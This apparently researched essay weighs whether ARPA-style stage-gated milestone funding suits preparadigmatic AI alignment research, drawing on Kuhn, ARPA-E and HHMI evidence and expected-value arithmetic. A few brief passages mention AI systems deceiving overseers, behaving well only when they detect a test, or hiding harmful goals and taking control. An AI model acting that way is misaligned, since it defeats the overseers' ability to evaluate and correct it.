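# Does stage-gated milestone funding suit preparadigmatic AI alignment research?

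## What are stage-gated funding and preparadigmatic research?

Stage-gated funding pays for research in instalments. The funder and the research team agree on milestones, which are results the team will deliver by stated dates, and the funder releases money for one stage of work at a time. Between stages, the funder holds a planned review, called a gate, and makes a go/no-go decision on whether to continue, change or stop the project. Many people associate the practice with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Several governments and departments have since copied DARPA, including the US Department of Energy with ARPA-E and the United Kingdom with its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

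A preparadigmatic field is one whose researchers do not yet share problems, methods and standards for judging a solution. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and many people now apply it to alignment research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than their overseers. Stage-gated funding fits a preparadigmatic field awkwardly, because at each gate the funder compares a result with a standard written months earlier, and the field has few agreed standards.

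### A project meets its gate

A hypothetical ARPA-style agency wants cheaper batteries for the electricity grid. Its timetable and budget follow ARPA-E's, as *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes them. The funded team and its battery are fictional.

The agency hires an electrochemist from a university as programme manager (ARPA-E and ARIA say "programme director") on a three-year contract. She can spend up to half of it deciding what the programme should be. She visits laboratories and companies, holds workshops, and looks for a bottleneck that nobody else is paying to remove. She then pitches a programme to the agency's leaders, who accept it or send her back to explore further. Her target is energy storage at $100 per kilowatt-hour. ARPA-E used that figure in a real programme in 2010, when it meant a large drop in cost, and the industry later adopted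 it as a benchmark. The leaders give her $30 million, enough to fund ten teams at $3 million each.

Next she picks the teams. Outside experts score the proposals, but she doesn't have to follow the scores, and she chooses one battery design on which the experts disagreed. Real managers often do this. About half of the projects that ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 had review scores too low to have won the money on their own.

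The team's agreement has three stages, each lasting a year and worth $1 million. By month twelve, the team must show a cell that keeps 80 per cent of its capacity after 500 charges. By month twenty-four, it must show a larger prototype with a projected cost below the programme's target. The team reports every quarter. At month six, its cells are failing after 200 charges, and the team blames the membrane that separates the two halves of the cell. The manager knows a company that makes better membranes, so she introduces the team to it and lets them shift some money from modelling to testing.

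At the gate, the best cell has lasted 430 charges, so the team has missed its milestone. A manager who followed the agreement to the letter would stop there, but this one has discretion and wants to know why the cell fell short. If the new membrane arrived only in month ten, four more months of work might settle the matter cheaply. If the chemistry itself decays, spending another $2 million will produce the same result. She can release the second million, grant a short extension with a revised milestone, or end the project and give the money to another team. Any of these choices may be wrong. A false pass continues a project that will fail, and a false stop ends one that would have succeeded. She will probably find out about a false pass but seldom about a false stop, because the team won't finish a battery whose project has ended.

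ARPA-E's records suggest that its managers use the power to stop projects as one tool among several. They expanded budgets and schedules more often than they cut them, and they were far more likely to terminate projects that had missed major milestones. Azoulay and colleagues took these findings from an analysis by two of them that was unpublished at the time. The figures are correlations, and they show that managers acted on milestones but not whether the terminated projects should have been stopped.

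If the electrochemist spends eighteen months on design, her contract will run out about halfway through the project. Some managers stay for as long as five years, but if she does not, her successor will make the month-twenty-four decision about a project that she chose to fund.

### Where the gate sits in the ARPA model

The ARPA model is research funding in which fixed-term programme managers design a programme, choose the teams and actively manage their projects. Azoulay and colleagues break it into four elements:

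1. **Flexible organisation.** The agency answers directly to the top of its department, has few layers of management, hires outside civil-service rules and can sign unusual contracts quickly.
2. **Programme design by the manager.** Ideas for programmes come from the managers, who work them out with researchers and users.
3. **Discretion in selection.** The manager decides whom to fund, with or without advice from reviewers.
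4. **Active project management.** The funder keeps control over tasks, budgets and goals after the money starts to flow.

Gates belong only to active project management. The electrochemist could have worked in the same nimble agency, designed the same programme, chosen the same ten teams and then given each of them $3 million for three years with no gates. Active management also includes practices that required no go/no-go decision, such as introducing the membrane company and moving money between tasks.

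DARPA required quarterly reports in the 1960s, 1970s, 1990s and 2000s, but its emphasis on milestones varied. Directors George Heilmeier (1975–1977) and Tony Tether (2001–2008) emphasized milestones and go/no-go reviews, and under Tether a missed milestone could end a project. In the 1960s and 1990s, the agency issued broad announcements and bet on the right people. In the 2019 slides *ARPA*, Fuchs sums up the Heilmeier years as "mid-term exams" and the 1960s as a search for the best people. The slides also include a DARPA manager's story about asking for evidence before funding, without a schedule or contract. A researcher brought him a graph with two data points. The manager told him that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third. The researcher faxed it the next day and received a small exploratory grant.

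Funders at the other end of the range choose a person, pay for years and leave the direction to them. The standard example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American biomedical charity with the motto "people, not projects", which lets its investigators change course whenever they like. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso found in 2011 that these investigators published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists on US National Institutes of Health grants with predefined aims. The result supports giving good scientists freedom, but it is weaker evidence against gates, because a grant with predefined aims differs from a contract that a manager can renegotiate every quarter.

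An ARPA agency takes some of that freedom away from the researcher. Azoulay and colleagues defend this by arguing that the programme manager explores instead, by choosing the problem and backing several rival approaches, while each team works to a tighter brief. The argument depends heavily on the manager. If a team discovers halfway through that the whole programme is addressing the wrong problem, it has to persuade her, whereas a Hughes investigator would simply start on something else.

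### Kuhn on fields without a paradigm

Kuhn used "paradigm" for a concrete scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that draws a lasting group of researchers away from competing approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such an achievement suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and supplies the standard by which researchers judge a proposed solution. Kuhn called research based on a paradigm "normal science". Like someone doing a crossword, a researcher doing normal science expects a reasonable chance of success.

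Before a field has its first paradigm, it is split into competing schools. Kuhn described optics before Newton, when one school thought light was particles coming off objects, another thought it was a change in the medium between object and eye, and a third thought something came out of the eye. Each school treated the phenomena it explained best as the important ones and added ad hoc explanations for the rest. With no shared starting point, each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and much of the writing went into arguing with other schools. Kuhn thought these people were scientists who made real discoveries, but that their combined work was something less than science.

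Researchers in such a field also could not tell which facts mattered. Early accounts of electricity almost never mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod then bounces off it, because the bounce looked mechanical. Later researchers recognised it as electrical repulsion.

The early history of electricity shows why it is hard to set milestones for a field that has no paradigm. By the early 1740s, one school held that electricity was a fluid that could run through conductors. Its theory did poorly at explaining the known cases of attraction and repulsion, but it led people to try bottling the fluid, which produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than anything else to make his theory the paradigm. A funder in 1740 who had set the milestone "account for most known attractions and repulsions" would have stopped the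 fluid theorists shortly before their best result. We know this only in hindsight, and many other schools deserved to lose their funding. The fluid theorists also knew what they wanted to try next, so a funder who accepted their assumptions could have written sensible milestones for them, but members of a rival school would have had little reason to accept those milestones as progress.

The battery project did not have this problem. Whatever the reviewers thought of its chemistry, electrochemists agree on what a charge cycle is and why a battery that lasts for more of them is better.

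### What alignment researchers mean by the word

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, called the field "largely preparadigmatic" in a list of project ideas on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that if alignment needs a paradigm shift before it can make substantial progress on systems more capable than people, funders must decide whether to fund steady improvement on chosen metrics or mostly fund long shots. He left the question open and suggested studying whether past paradigm shifts grew out of incremental work. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* also calls the field preparadigmatic, because there is no universally agreed description of the alignment problem. According to the guide, research groups build their agendas on very different formulations of the problem, and some people doubt that the field will ever converge on one.

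Researchers still disagree about what the alignment problem is. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that are all called alignment. On the first, an AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers want. On the second, it is misaligned if its use creates or worsens undesirable social trends. The third concerns powerful future systems that might pursue harmful goals of their own and take control from people. These ideals can conflict. Suppose a team promises to halve the rate at which a language model states falsehoods. Researchers who worry about misinformation would count that as progress. Some who worry about a takeover would object, because the same work may make a system more competent and more aware of its situation, and so better able to deceive its overseers. Jha and colleagues grant that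 some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several ideals at once. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often the conflicts arise.

This leads to disagreement about methods. Researchers who fear an AI takeover cannot experiment on the systems that worry them, because nobody has built those systems. They study stand-ins in present-day models instead, and argue about how far the results carry over. Their critics call this work speculative and prefer to study harms they can already document. In agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are, much of the work is finding definitions. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* describes that field, and alignment more generally, as lacking an agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, but adds that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of phenomena they want to explain.

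It is also unclear what would count as a solution. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that ordinary AI research tries to show that a system can do something, while alignment research has to show that a system will not do certain things, even under pressure. On this view, the 0.1 per cent of cases that a system fails on a test are more informative than its score of 99.9 per cent. A system might also behave well only because it has detected the test. In a pilot with a single coder, Navaie reviewed ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. This is thin evidence, but it fits a field without a settled way of certifying results. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes much further and argues that alignment is poorly defined and, wherever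 it is defined concretely, unsolvable.

The label also has critics. A contributor to *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress*, an online discussion, suspected that most people who use it have not read Kuhn and may not mean the same thing by it. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) rejects it for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, which he thinks has a paradigm that is now in crisis. Researchers also disagree about how much remains to be done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that one researcher left his job because he expects current methods to suffice, a view the article disputes.

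### Two separate questions

Whether gates suit preparadigmatic work is a separate question from whether the ARPA model can do without them. The first depends on whether a manager can write a milestone a year ahead such that missing it would show something about the idea. As for the second, a funder who gave up on milestones might still want a programme manager to choose the problem, pick the teams and bring them together.

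Azoulay and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would work. They suggest the four elements support one another, so a funder who adopts only some of them gets less from each. For example, a manager who backs proposals that divide the reviewers takes on extra risk, which she can limit by ending poorly performing projects early. They present the idea as a proposal and note that nobody has yet explored such interactions in research funding. They also think the model needs a mission with quantifiable goals.

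*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology by a former programme manager at DARPA and IARPA (the intelligence agencies' version), argues that many important problems belong with an ARPA precisely because there is no credible way at the outset to measure whether a solution will work. It still calls for programmes to end, and relies on the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions from "What are you trying to do?" to "Who cares?", as a fixed basis for saying yes or no. Managers would also record their predictions of success in advance, so that the agency learns from failures. In principle, this lets an agency stop work without an agreed metric. Outsiders can hardly check whether it is strict enough in practice because ARPA agencies are, as the essay admits, famously opaque.

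## When does a gate improve a research portfolio, and when does it harm one?

A funder loses something from both false passes and false stops, so the case for a gate depends on how often reviewers make each mistake and how large the resulting loss is. An example with invented figures leads to a simple rule.

### The arithmetic of stopping a project

Suppose the first stage of a project costs £1m and the second £4m. The project has a 10 per cent chance of success, and a success is worth £60m. A funder who pays for both stages whatever happens spends £5m for an expected return of £6m, so the project has an expected net value of £1m.

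Now suppose the funder reviews each project after stage 1. Let s be the chance that the review passes a project that would succeed, and f the chance that it passes one that would fail. A perfect review has s = 1 and f = 0, so the funder always pays the first £1m but pays the other £4m only for the one project in ten that would succeed. The expected value per project is then 0.1 × (£60m − £4m) − £1m, or £4.6m.

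Real reviewers make mistakes. Write p for the chance of success, V for the value of a success and C for the cost of stage 2. Then:

Expected value = ps(V − C) − (1 − p)fC − cost of stage 1

If the review passes 80 per cent of the good projects and 20 per cent of the bad ones, the expected value is £2.76m, which is well below that of a perfect review but better than having no gate. If the funder decides by coin toss, the expected value falls to £0, because the funder rejects half of the good projects and still pays for stage 2 of half the bad ones.

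Comparing the formula with the value of an ungated project gives the rule. A gate helps only if:

(1 − p)(1 − f)C > p(1 − s)(V − C)

The left side is the money saved by stopping projects that would have failed, and the right side is the value lost by stopping projects that would have succeeded. For the 80/20 gate, the funder saves £2.88m and loses £1.12m, a net gain of £1.76m per project.

The same rule has a more intuitive form. Stage 2 costs £4m for a shot at £60m, so it is worth paying for whenever the chance of success is above 6.7 per cent. A project that fails the 80/20 review has only a 2.7 per cent chance left, so the funder should stop it. A project that loses the coin toss still has its original 10 per cent chance, so the funder should carry on. A sensible funder would ignore the coin, and it follows that an uninformative review lowers the value of a project only if the funder feels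 bound to obey it. (The review also costs something to run, and it may change what researchers attempt, which the formula leaves out.)

Economists call the right to invest further, without an obligation to do so, a real option. Azoulay and colleagues cite work on real options to support active project management. A manager who can delay, shrink, expand, redirect or abandon a project can limit losses while keeping the potential gains, and this flexibility is more valuable when the payoff is more uncertain. But the option to stop has value only if stage 1 reduces the reviewers' uncertainty before they decide whether to continue.

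### Long shots, large prizes and scarce money

In the example, with the other figures unchanged, the 80/20 gate helps when the chance of success is below about 22 per cent, because most of the projects it stops would have failed anyway. It does harm when success is more likely than that. A low chance of success is therefore a reason to use the gate in this example, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to fund research without one.

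A very large prize is a better argument against a strict gate. If a success is worth £200m instead of £60m, the project is worth £13.96m with the 80/20 gate and £15m with no gate, because the savings from stopping bad projects no longer cover the loss from stopping good ones. An easier milestone, which 95 per cent of good projects and 50 per cent of bad ones would pass, raises the value to £15.82m, so even a funder who mainly wants to avoid missing a breakthrough gains by stopping the plainly hopeless projects.

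So far, each pound saved has counted as worth one pound. A funder with a fixed budget and a queue of equally good proposals can get more than a pound's worth of value from it by funding more first stages. The table again uses a prize of £60m and shows both cases.

| Gate | s | f | Expected value of one project | Expected successes from a £100m budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | £1.00m | 2.0 |
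| Perfect | 1 | 0 | £4.60m | 7.1 |
| 80/20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | £2.76m | 3.9 |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.5 | £2.52m | 3.0 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.05 | £1.62m | 3.6 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | £0 | 1.7 |

The strict gate ends half of the projects that would have succeeded. It is a poor choice when projects are judged one at a time, but with a fixed budget it produces nearly twice as many successes as having no gate, because the funder can start about 72 projects instead of 20. The last column does not depend on the value of a success, so a fixed budget weakens the argument from large prizes.

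How readily a funder should stop a project depends on how many other promising teams it could fund instead. A funder with 72 promising teams to choose from should stop sooner than one that can find only 20 teams worth backing in the whole field, because the second funder has nowhere better to put the money.

### Why a preparadigmatic field hides the numbers

A battery funder could roughly estimate s and f from past programmes by checking how earlier prototypes did at twelve months and which of them became products. To do the same for alignment research, a funder would need a record of finished projects and some agreement about which of them succeeded, but researchers can't reach that agreement without shared standards. The record would also be biased, since nobody observes what a stopped project would have found. A funder could measure its false stops by continuing a random sample of the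 projects that its reviewers want to end, but few funders would want to pay for those projects.

With f fixed at 0.2, the gate in the example breaks even when s is about 0.49, so a funder who can say only that s lies between 0.3 and 0.9 doesn't know whether the gate is helping. The estimate of f is no more reliable, because f rises when teams learn to meet the milestone without making progress on the problem.

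The chance of success is hard to estimate because there are few comparable projects. The value of a success depends on what problem the funder thinks alignment is. By Jha and colleagues' reasoning, one funder could place a large value on a more truthful language model and another a negative value, even if they agreed on every experimental result.

The errors may also come in clusters. Clustering doesn't change the average value of a project, which is what the formula gives, but it matters for a portfolio. Suppose three teams would all succeed, and each has a 20 per cent chance of a false stop. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, they will stop all three teams less than 1 per cent of the time. If the mistake comes from a standard applied to all three, they will stop all three 20 per cent of the time. The imaginary funder of 1740 would have stopped all the fluid theorists in this way.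 Spreading money across rival schools gives little protection against such mistakes if one school writes all the milestones.

### Gates change what researchers try

The calculation also assumes that the prospect of a gate doesn't change the project. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) drops that assumption. In his model, a worker acts over two periods and can use a familiar method with known odds, try a new method with unknown odds, or shirk. The new method initially looks worse, but if it works in the first period, the worker learns that it is better than the familiar one and can use it again.

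A simplified version with made-up numbers shows the effect of a threat to stop funding. The familiar method works half the time. The new method has a 35 per cent chance of always working, and otherwise it never works. A researcher who uses the familiar method for two years can expect 1.0 successes. One who tries the new method can expect 0.35 in the first year. In the second year, she keeps the new method if it worked and returns to the familiar one if it didn't, which adds 0.675. Her total is 1.025, so trying the new method is slightly better.

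Now suppose the funder announces that anyone without a success in the first year will lose the second year's money. Exploring then yields 0.70 successes on average and the familiar method yields 0.75, so a researcher who wants successes will choose the latter. A failure in year one does prove that the new method is useless, so rejecting it is correct. The harm comes from also ending the researcher's funding, when she had a good use for the second year.

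In Manso's full model, the employer also sets pay, which has to lead the worker to pick the right method and not shirk. To get good work with a familiar method, the employer rewards success and punishes failure in both periods. To get exploration, the employer should tolerate or even reward early failure and save the main reward for late success. A bonus for early success would pull the worker back to the method with better immediate odds. Job security also helps, because the worker can fail early without being fired. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter in the National Academies' 2017 assessment of the agency, draws the same contrast from Manso: short-term contracts and strict termination rules suit incremental improvement, while exploration needs tolerance of failure and long horizons.

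Manso also prescribes timely feedback, which need not carry a threat of termination. In the two-year example, suppose a researcher tries the new method but can't tell at the end of year one whether it worked. Her best choice for year two is then the familiar method, which gives her an expected total of only 0.85 successes, less than if she had never explored. If she knows the result and is free to act on it, the expected total rises to 1.025. A funder can therefore hold a demanding review every few months and tell a team bluntly that its approach isn't working, without cutting its funding. The drawback is that a team that is bad, or has stopped trying, keeps its funding for longer.

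### What the Hughes investigators show

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds scientists in roughly the way Manso recommends, and he helped test that approach. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), the first version of the 2011 study mentioned earlier, compared HHMI investigators with scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH grants had short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little forgiveness for failure at renewal.

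Since HHMI picks exceptional people, a raw comparison would make its funding look more effective than it is. The researchers gave more weight to NIH scientists whose past careers resembled those of the HHMI group, then compared how each group's output changed after appointment. According to MIT News, the control groups in the 2009 draft were 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to its most promising grantees. The HHMI investigators produced twice as many papers in the top 5 per cent by citations as the prize winners. In the 2011 version, the increase in papers in the top 1 per cent was 96 per cent. The HHMI investigators also began using more new keywords to describe their work, a rough sign that they had moved into new subjects.

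The HHMI investigators also "flopped" more often than their NIH counterparts, according to Azoulay (2015), *Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health*, a teaching case with a fictional frame around sourced facts. A lenient gate should produce this combination of more hits and more flops, since it lets through more of both.

HHMI has gates too, however, so the study doesn't compare gates with no gates. HHMI's awards run for five years, and it usually renews them at least once. The serious review typically comes at about ten years, when a panel of elite scientists can end the appointment. If it does, HHMI pays for two more years so that the laboratory doesn't have to close. A standard NIH grant runs for three to five years and requires annual reports, which officials check against the original aims. Any of these differences could explain the result, as could differences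 in how much feedback the schemes give and whether they fund a person or a project.

Azoulay adds that the study wasn't randomised and that its budget data were too patchy to separate the effect of HHMI's rules from the effect of its money. Matching scientists on their past records also can't rule out that HHMI's selectors saw promise that the records didn't show.

The same teaching case describes Mario Capecchi, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and thought that the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They funded the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and the reviewers who renewed his grant wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work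 in 2007.

The Capecchi case, which people cite against cautious review, also includes a review that worked. The 1980 forecast was wrong, but the 1984 review looked at results and got the answer right. Capecchi said that the NIH would have cut him off if he had lacked good data by then. The project survived because it had four years without interference before it faced a gate. However, scientists who took the same gamble and had nothing to show by year four don't appear in teaching cases.

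### What ARPA-E's managers did with their gates

ARPA agencies run much tighter reviews than HHMI, and the best data on them come from ARPA-E. DARPA is older and larger, but Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had gained access to its internal archives. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney gained access to ARPA-E's records as consultants to the National Academies, and most of the published numbers, including those in the Academies' chapter, come from their work. Because these results draw on the same records, they don't independently confirm one another.

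ARPA-E's managers often funded projects that reviewers had scored too low to win on their own. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 full proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent had average scores too low to win on their own. That share would have been close to 69 per cent if the managers had ignored the scores completely, so they gave the reviewers some weight. Between two proposals with the same average, they tended to choose the one on which the reviewers disagreed more. One enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, while one hostile reviewer did it little harm.

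The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and commercial activity. This is reassuring, but the sample was small. The estimated difference in patent applications was 2.6 percentage points in favour of the low scorers, with a standard error of 11.6 points, so the study could easily have missed a large gap in either direction. Projects with one very low score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney also had no data on what became of rejected proposals, and the energy technologies ARPA-E hopes for take decades to arrive.

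Once a project was running, its manager rated it green, yellow or red every quarter. Red meant the team had missed a go/no-go milestone and might not recover. The National Academies found that 55 per cent of the quarterly ratings were green, 38 per cent yellow and 7 per cent red. A red project had a 34 per cent chance of a better rating in the next quarter. Some projects stayed red for several quarters in a row, then recovered and ran to the end. A rule that ended any project after two consecutive reds would have stopped these projects mistakenly, at least by the agency's own ratings.

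Managers changed milestones during projects. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any change is probably higher because the database didn't record edits to existing milestones. When a team missed a target, the manager asked what it had learned, and might then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team hit its targets easily, the manager might make the later ones harder. Managers also tended to extend projects, adding an average of half a year and $0.2 million to awards that averaged about $2.3 million.

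They seldom used the power to stop projects. The National Academies count 25 early terminations among 440 completed projects, or about 6 per cent, but elsewhere in the chapter they give the total as 234, which would make the rate about 11 per cent. Physics Today's *ARPA-E a success by some measures remains fragile* reported a similar figure from the agency's acting director in about 2014, when ARPA-E had terminated 18 of the 362 projects it had funded. Missed milestones were the most common reason, and all but three of the terminated projects finished on a red rating.

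This is a very lenient gate. In the invented example, where nine projects in ten fail, a funder who stopped 6 per cent of projects would save at most £0.24m per project, compared with £3.6m for a perfect gate. If ARPA-E's projects fail about as often, terminations can account for only a small part of the value of active management. Either the rest comes from redirecting teams that are still running, or the managers are continuing many projects that they should stop. The second explanation is plausible because the managers chose the projects themselves.

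*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that managers' changes to projects responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budgets or timelines were cut were also less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management reduced risk across the portfolio. We would expect the cut projects to produce less if managers were good at spotting weak projects, but the cuts could also have damaged sound projects by making teams drop experiments halfway through. Estimating s would require knowing what the cut projects would have done with their full budgets.

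The records give better evidence on whether a project suffers when the manager who chose it leaves. About 70 per cent of projects changed manager at least once. After controlling for the type of organisation and the initial size and length of the award, the National Academies found no relationship between a change of manager and early termination or a red finish. Projects that changed manager were, if anything, more likely to lead to a patent application. The electrochemist's successor may judge her battery project about as well as she would have, at least if both know what makes a good battery.

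### Later work on staged funding

Venture capitalists also stage their money, and they have gone further than ARPA-E in using small first stages. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* that after cloud computing made some kinds of company much cheaper to start, investors in the affected sectors put small sums into more start-ups, supervised them lightly and abandoned more of them. A cheaper first stage would also improve the 80/20 gate, which would yield about 7.0 successes from £100m instead of 3.9 if stage 1 cost £100,000 instead of £1m. The strategy depends on a cheap first stage that reveals a lot. A start-up can find out quickly whether anyone wants its product, but some research has no equivalent test.

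Gates also need people to run them. After the Department of Energy's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations lost many of its staff in 2025, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, judged that it was unlikely to be able to carry out in-depth project reviews at key decision points. Another office had agreed to provide independent assessments, but it had lost about 60 per cent of its own staff that year. A research agency's reviews are much smaller than those for these huge engineering projects, but the value of a gate still comes from what the reviewers learn. If a funder keeps the deadlines but loses the experts, its decisions move closer to chance.

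In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) analysed renewal decisions on more than 100,000 standard NIH research grants. They measured risk-taking in several ways, including how far investigators had moved from their earlier work. Riskier grants were markedly less likely to be renewed, and the penalty was larger in newer areas of research and for less experienced investigators. The study can't show that the panels were wrong in any given case, since a risky project that has produced little may deserve to end. It is still the most worrying recent result for a preparadigmatic field, because it suggests that reviewers penalize exploration most in the fields that most need it.

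An ARPA-style manager might do better than a panel, since ARPA-E's managers readily backed proposals that divided their reviewers. But choosing to back such a proposal is a different decision from continuing to fund it after it misses a milestone, and ARPA-E's managers could at least refer to a price per kilowatt-hour.

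## Does the ARPA model work only where progress is measurable?

Azoulay and colleagues think an ARPA agency needs quantifiable goals, such as a price for a kilowatt-hour of storage. They think the model is a poor fit for fields without such goals, however good the programme manager is. Other people who have run or studied ARPA agencies point out that DARPA has spent long periods funding work with few formal milestones, and they think a good manager can recognise a hopeless project without a number. If Azoulay and colleagues are right, an ARPA should stay out of much of alignment research.

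### What makes a field "ARPA-ble"

Azoulay and colleagues consider a field suited to the ARPA model, or "ARPA-ble," if it has a clear mission, a technology early in its improvement curve, and obstacles in the wider innovation system.

A clear mission is a practical outcome, such as cheap energy storage, from which a manager can work backwards to the research required to achieve it. This definition excludes research that aims only at understanding, such as high-energy physics. David Mowery told Congress in 2006 that DARPA's success also depended on having a single customer, the military. Azoulay and colleagues think the mission matters more than the customer, because the military now accounts for only a small fraction of demand for many technologies it relies on, including microprocessors.

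The condition about the improvement curve comes from the S-shaped line that often appears when a technology's performance is plotted against the research effort put into it. Early effort brings little improvement, later effort brings a lot, and eventually the gains shrink. An ARPA belongs at the bottom of the S, where the technology exists but few people have worked on it. ARPA-E's awards seem to fall in this region between basic and applied research, since they are more likely than similar awards elsewhere in the Department of Energy to produce both a patent and a publication.

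The last condition is that something stops private firms from developing the technology themselves. A new energy technology needs a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers as soon as it reaches the market. Secrecy rules may prevent a defence firm from selling its invention elsewhere. Pharmaceutical start-ups have an easier path, because they can take a drug through early trials and then sell themselves to a larger company.

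Azoulay and colleagues say an ARPA's mission must have quantifiable goals, and sub-goals whose progress a manager can track. They think the BRAIN Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health may be a poor fit for an ARPA. Its mission is "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain", but nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain.

The demand fits their view that a manager who backs divisive proposals has to limit her risk by cutting weak projects. A programme-level target gives her a benchmark for deciding which ones to cut. Without it, she takes the same risk without her main way of limiting it.

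This argument is sensible, but the BRAIN example doesn't fully support it. Windham's *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* describes a programme to help injured people control artificial arms with their brains. That is also neuroscience, and a manager could count how often a patient picks up a cup. A field can therefore contain measurable programmes even if nobody can measure the progress of the whole field. DARPA's own mission of "preventing technological surprises" is about as hard to quantify as understanding the brain. Azoulay and colleagues also don't compare ARPA programmes with vague goals to those with precise ones, so their condition is an untested judgement about fit.

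### Applying the conditions to alignment

Azoulay and colleagues don't discuss alignment, so applying their conditions to it is an inference.

The condition about private firms is the easiest to meet, at least for some of the work. An AI company can charge customers for a model that follows instructions well, but it captures only a small part of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe that would harm everyone, much as a defence firm does with national security. An ARPA would have good reason to leave ordinary instruction-following to the companies and fund work whose benefits they can't sell.

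Where alignment research sits on an S-curve depends on which part of the field we mean. Companies already train commercial models on people's ratings of their answers, so that technique may be well past the bottom of the curve. Agent foundations has no technology to plot. Tools for examining the inside of a neural network might be near the bottom, but to place them there we would need to decide what the vertical axis measures. Battery researchers can plot cost or capacity, but interpretability researchers would first have to agree on what makes one explanation of a network better than another. In practice, applying the S-curve condition therefore still requires a measure of progress.

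Alignment only partly meets the mission condition. Most alignment researchers want a practical outcome, and a manager could choose one of the three ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish and work backwards from it. She would have more trouble with the sub-goals. She could track how often a model states falsehoods, but she would have no comparable way to track whether a future system will have harmful goals that it hides. For someone worried mainly about an AI takeover, alignment looks more like the BRAIN Initiative than the battery programme.

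On a strict reading, an ARPA should fund only the alignment work that has a usable measure of progress and leave the rest to other funders. This fits the view of Azoulay and colleagues, who regard ARPA agencies as one part of a larger funding system. They also describe an arrangement, which they associate with the Gates Foundation, in which the funder chooses the mission and then lets researchers explore freely. An alignment funder could do the same by letting its managers choose the problem but not stop projects.

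### DARPA with and without milestones

DARPA has changed its approach to milestones several times. In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs traces the looser tradition to Jack Ruina, an electrical engineering professor who became the agency's third director in 1961. Ruina cared more about scientific merit than immediate military use. He let programme managers run their own research and encouraged them to accept unsolicited proposals, award contracts without competition and fund work several years ahead.

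The best-known product of that decade is the ARPANET, the predecessor of the internet. Azoulay and colleagues recount that the programme manager, Robert Taylor, passed over the large defence contractor Raytheon and chose a team that included the smaller firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, partly because he thought it was a better "cultural fit". That criterion would be hard to write into a milestone.

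During the Vietnam War, Congress restricted military research to projects with a direct military purpose, and the agency's managers lost some of this freedom. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, asked six questions of every proposal. Three were about measurement: what would count as success, what the milestones were, and how he would know the team was making progress. He went through all of the agency's funding orders to make sure they had concrete deliverables.

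Researchers regained much of their discretion in the 1990s and lost it again from 2001 under Tony Tether, whose go/no-go reviews typically came after six to nine months. In a programme on optical communication inside computer chips, for example, teams had nine months to build and demonstrate working silicon devices. Those that passed went on to a two-year phase, in which they designed networks to connect the devices and had to meet a quantitative milestone every six months. A further phase dealt with transferring the technology to the military or industry.

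Fuchs conducted more than fifty interviews to find out how these changes affected the work of a DARPA office that funded microelectronics. She found that the office's managers kept their informal methods. Both before and after 2001, they asked leading researchers for ideas, funded several groups working on a common theme, made the groups present their work to each other, and vouched for promising directions to companies and other funders. They also tried to keep DARPA from becoming a technology's permanent funder. This is good evidence that ARPA managers do much more than enforce milestones.

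It is weaker evidence that she can work in a field without measures. The semiconductor industry had some of the clearest performance targets in any technology because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The manager who asked for a third dot on a graph also relied on a shared theory. The graph showed how the bandgap, an electrical property, of a silicon-germanium alloy changed with the percentage of germanium, and the researcher told him that the dots followed the theory. One more dot could persuade him because physicists already agreed on what the dots meant. An alignment manager can also ask for a third data point, but researchers from another school may not accept that it is relevant.

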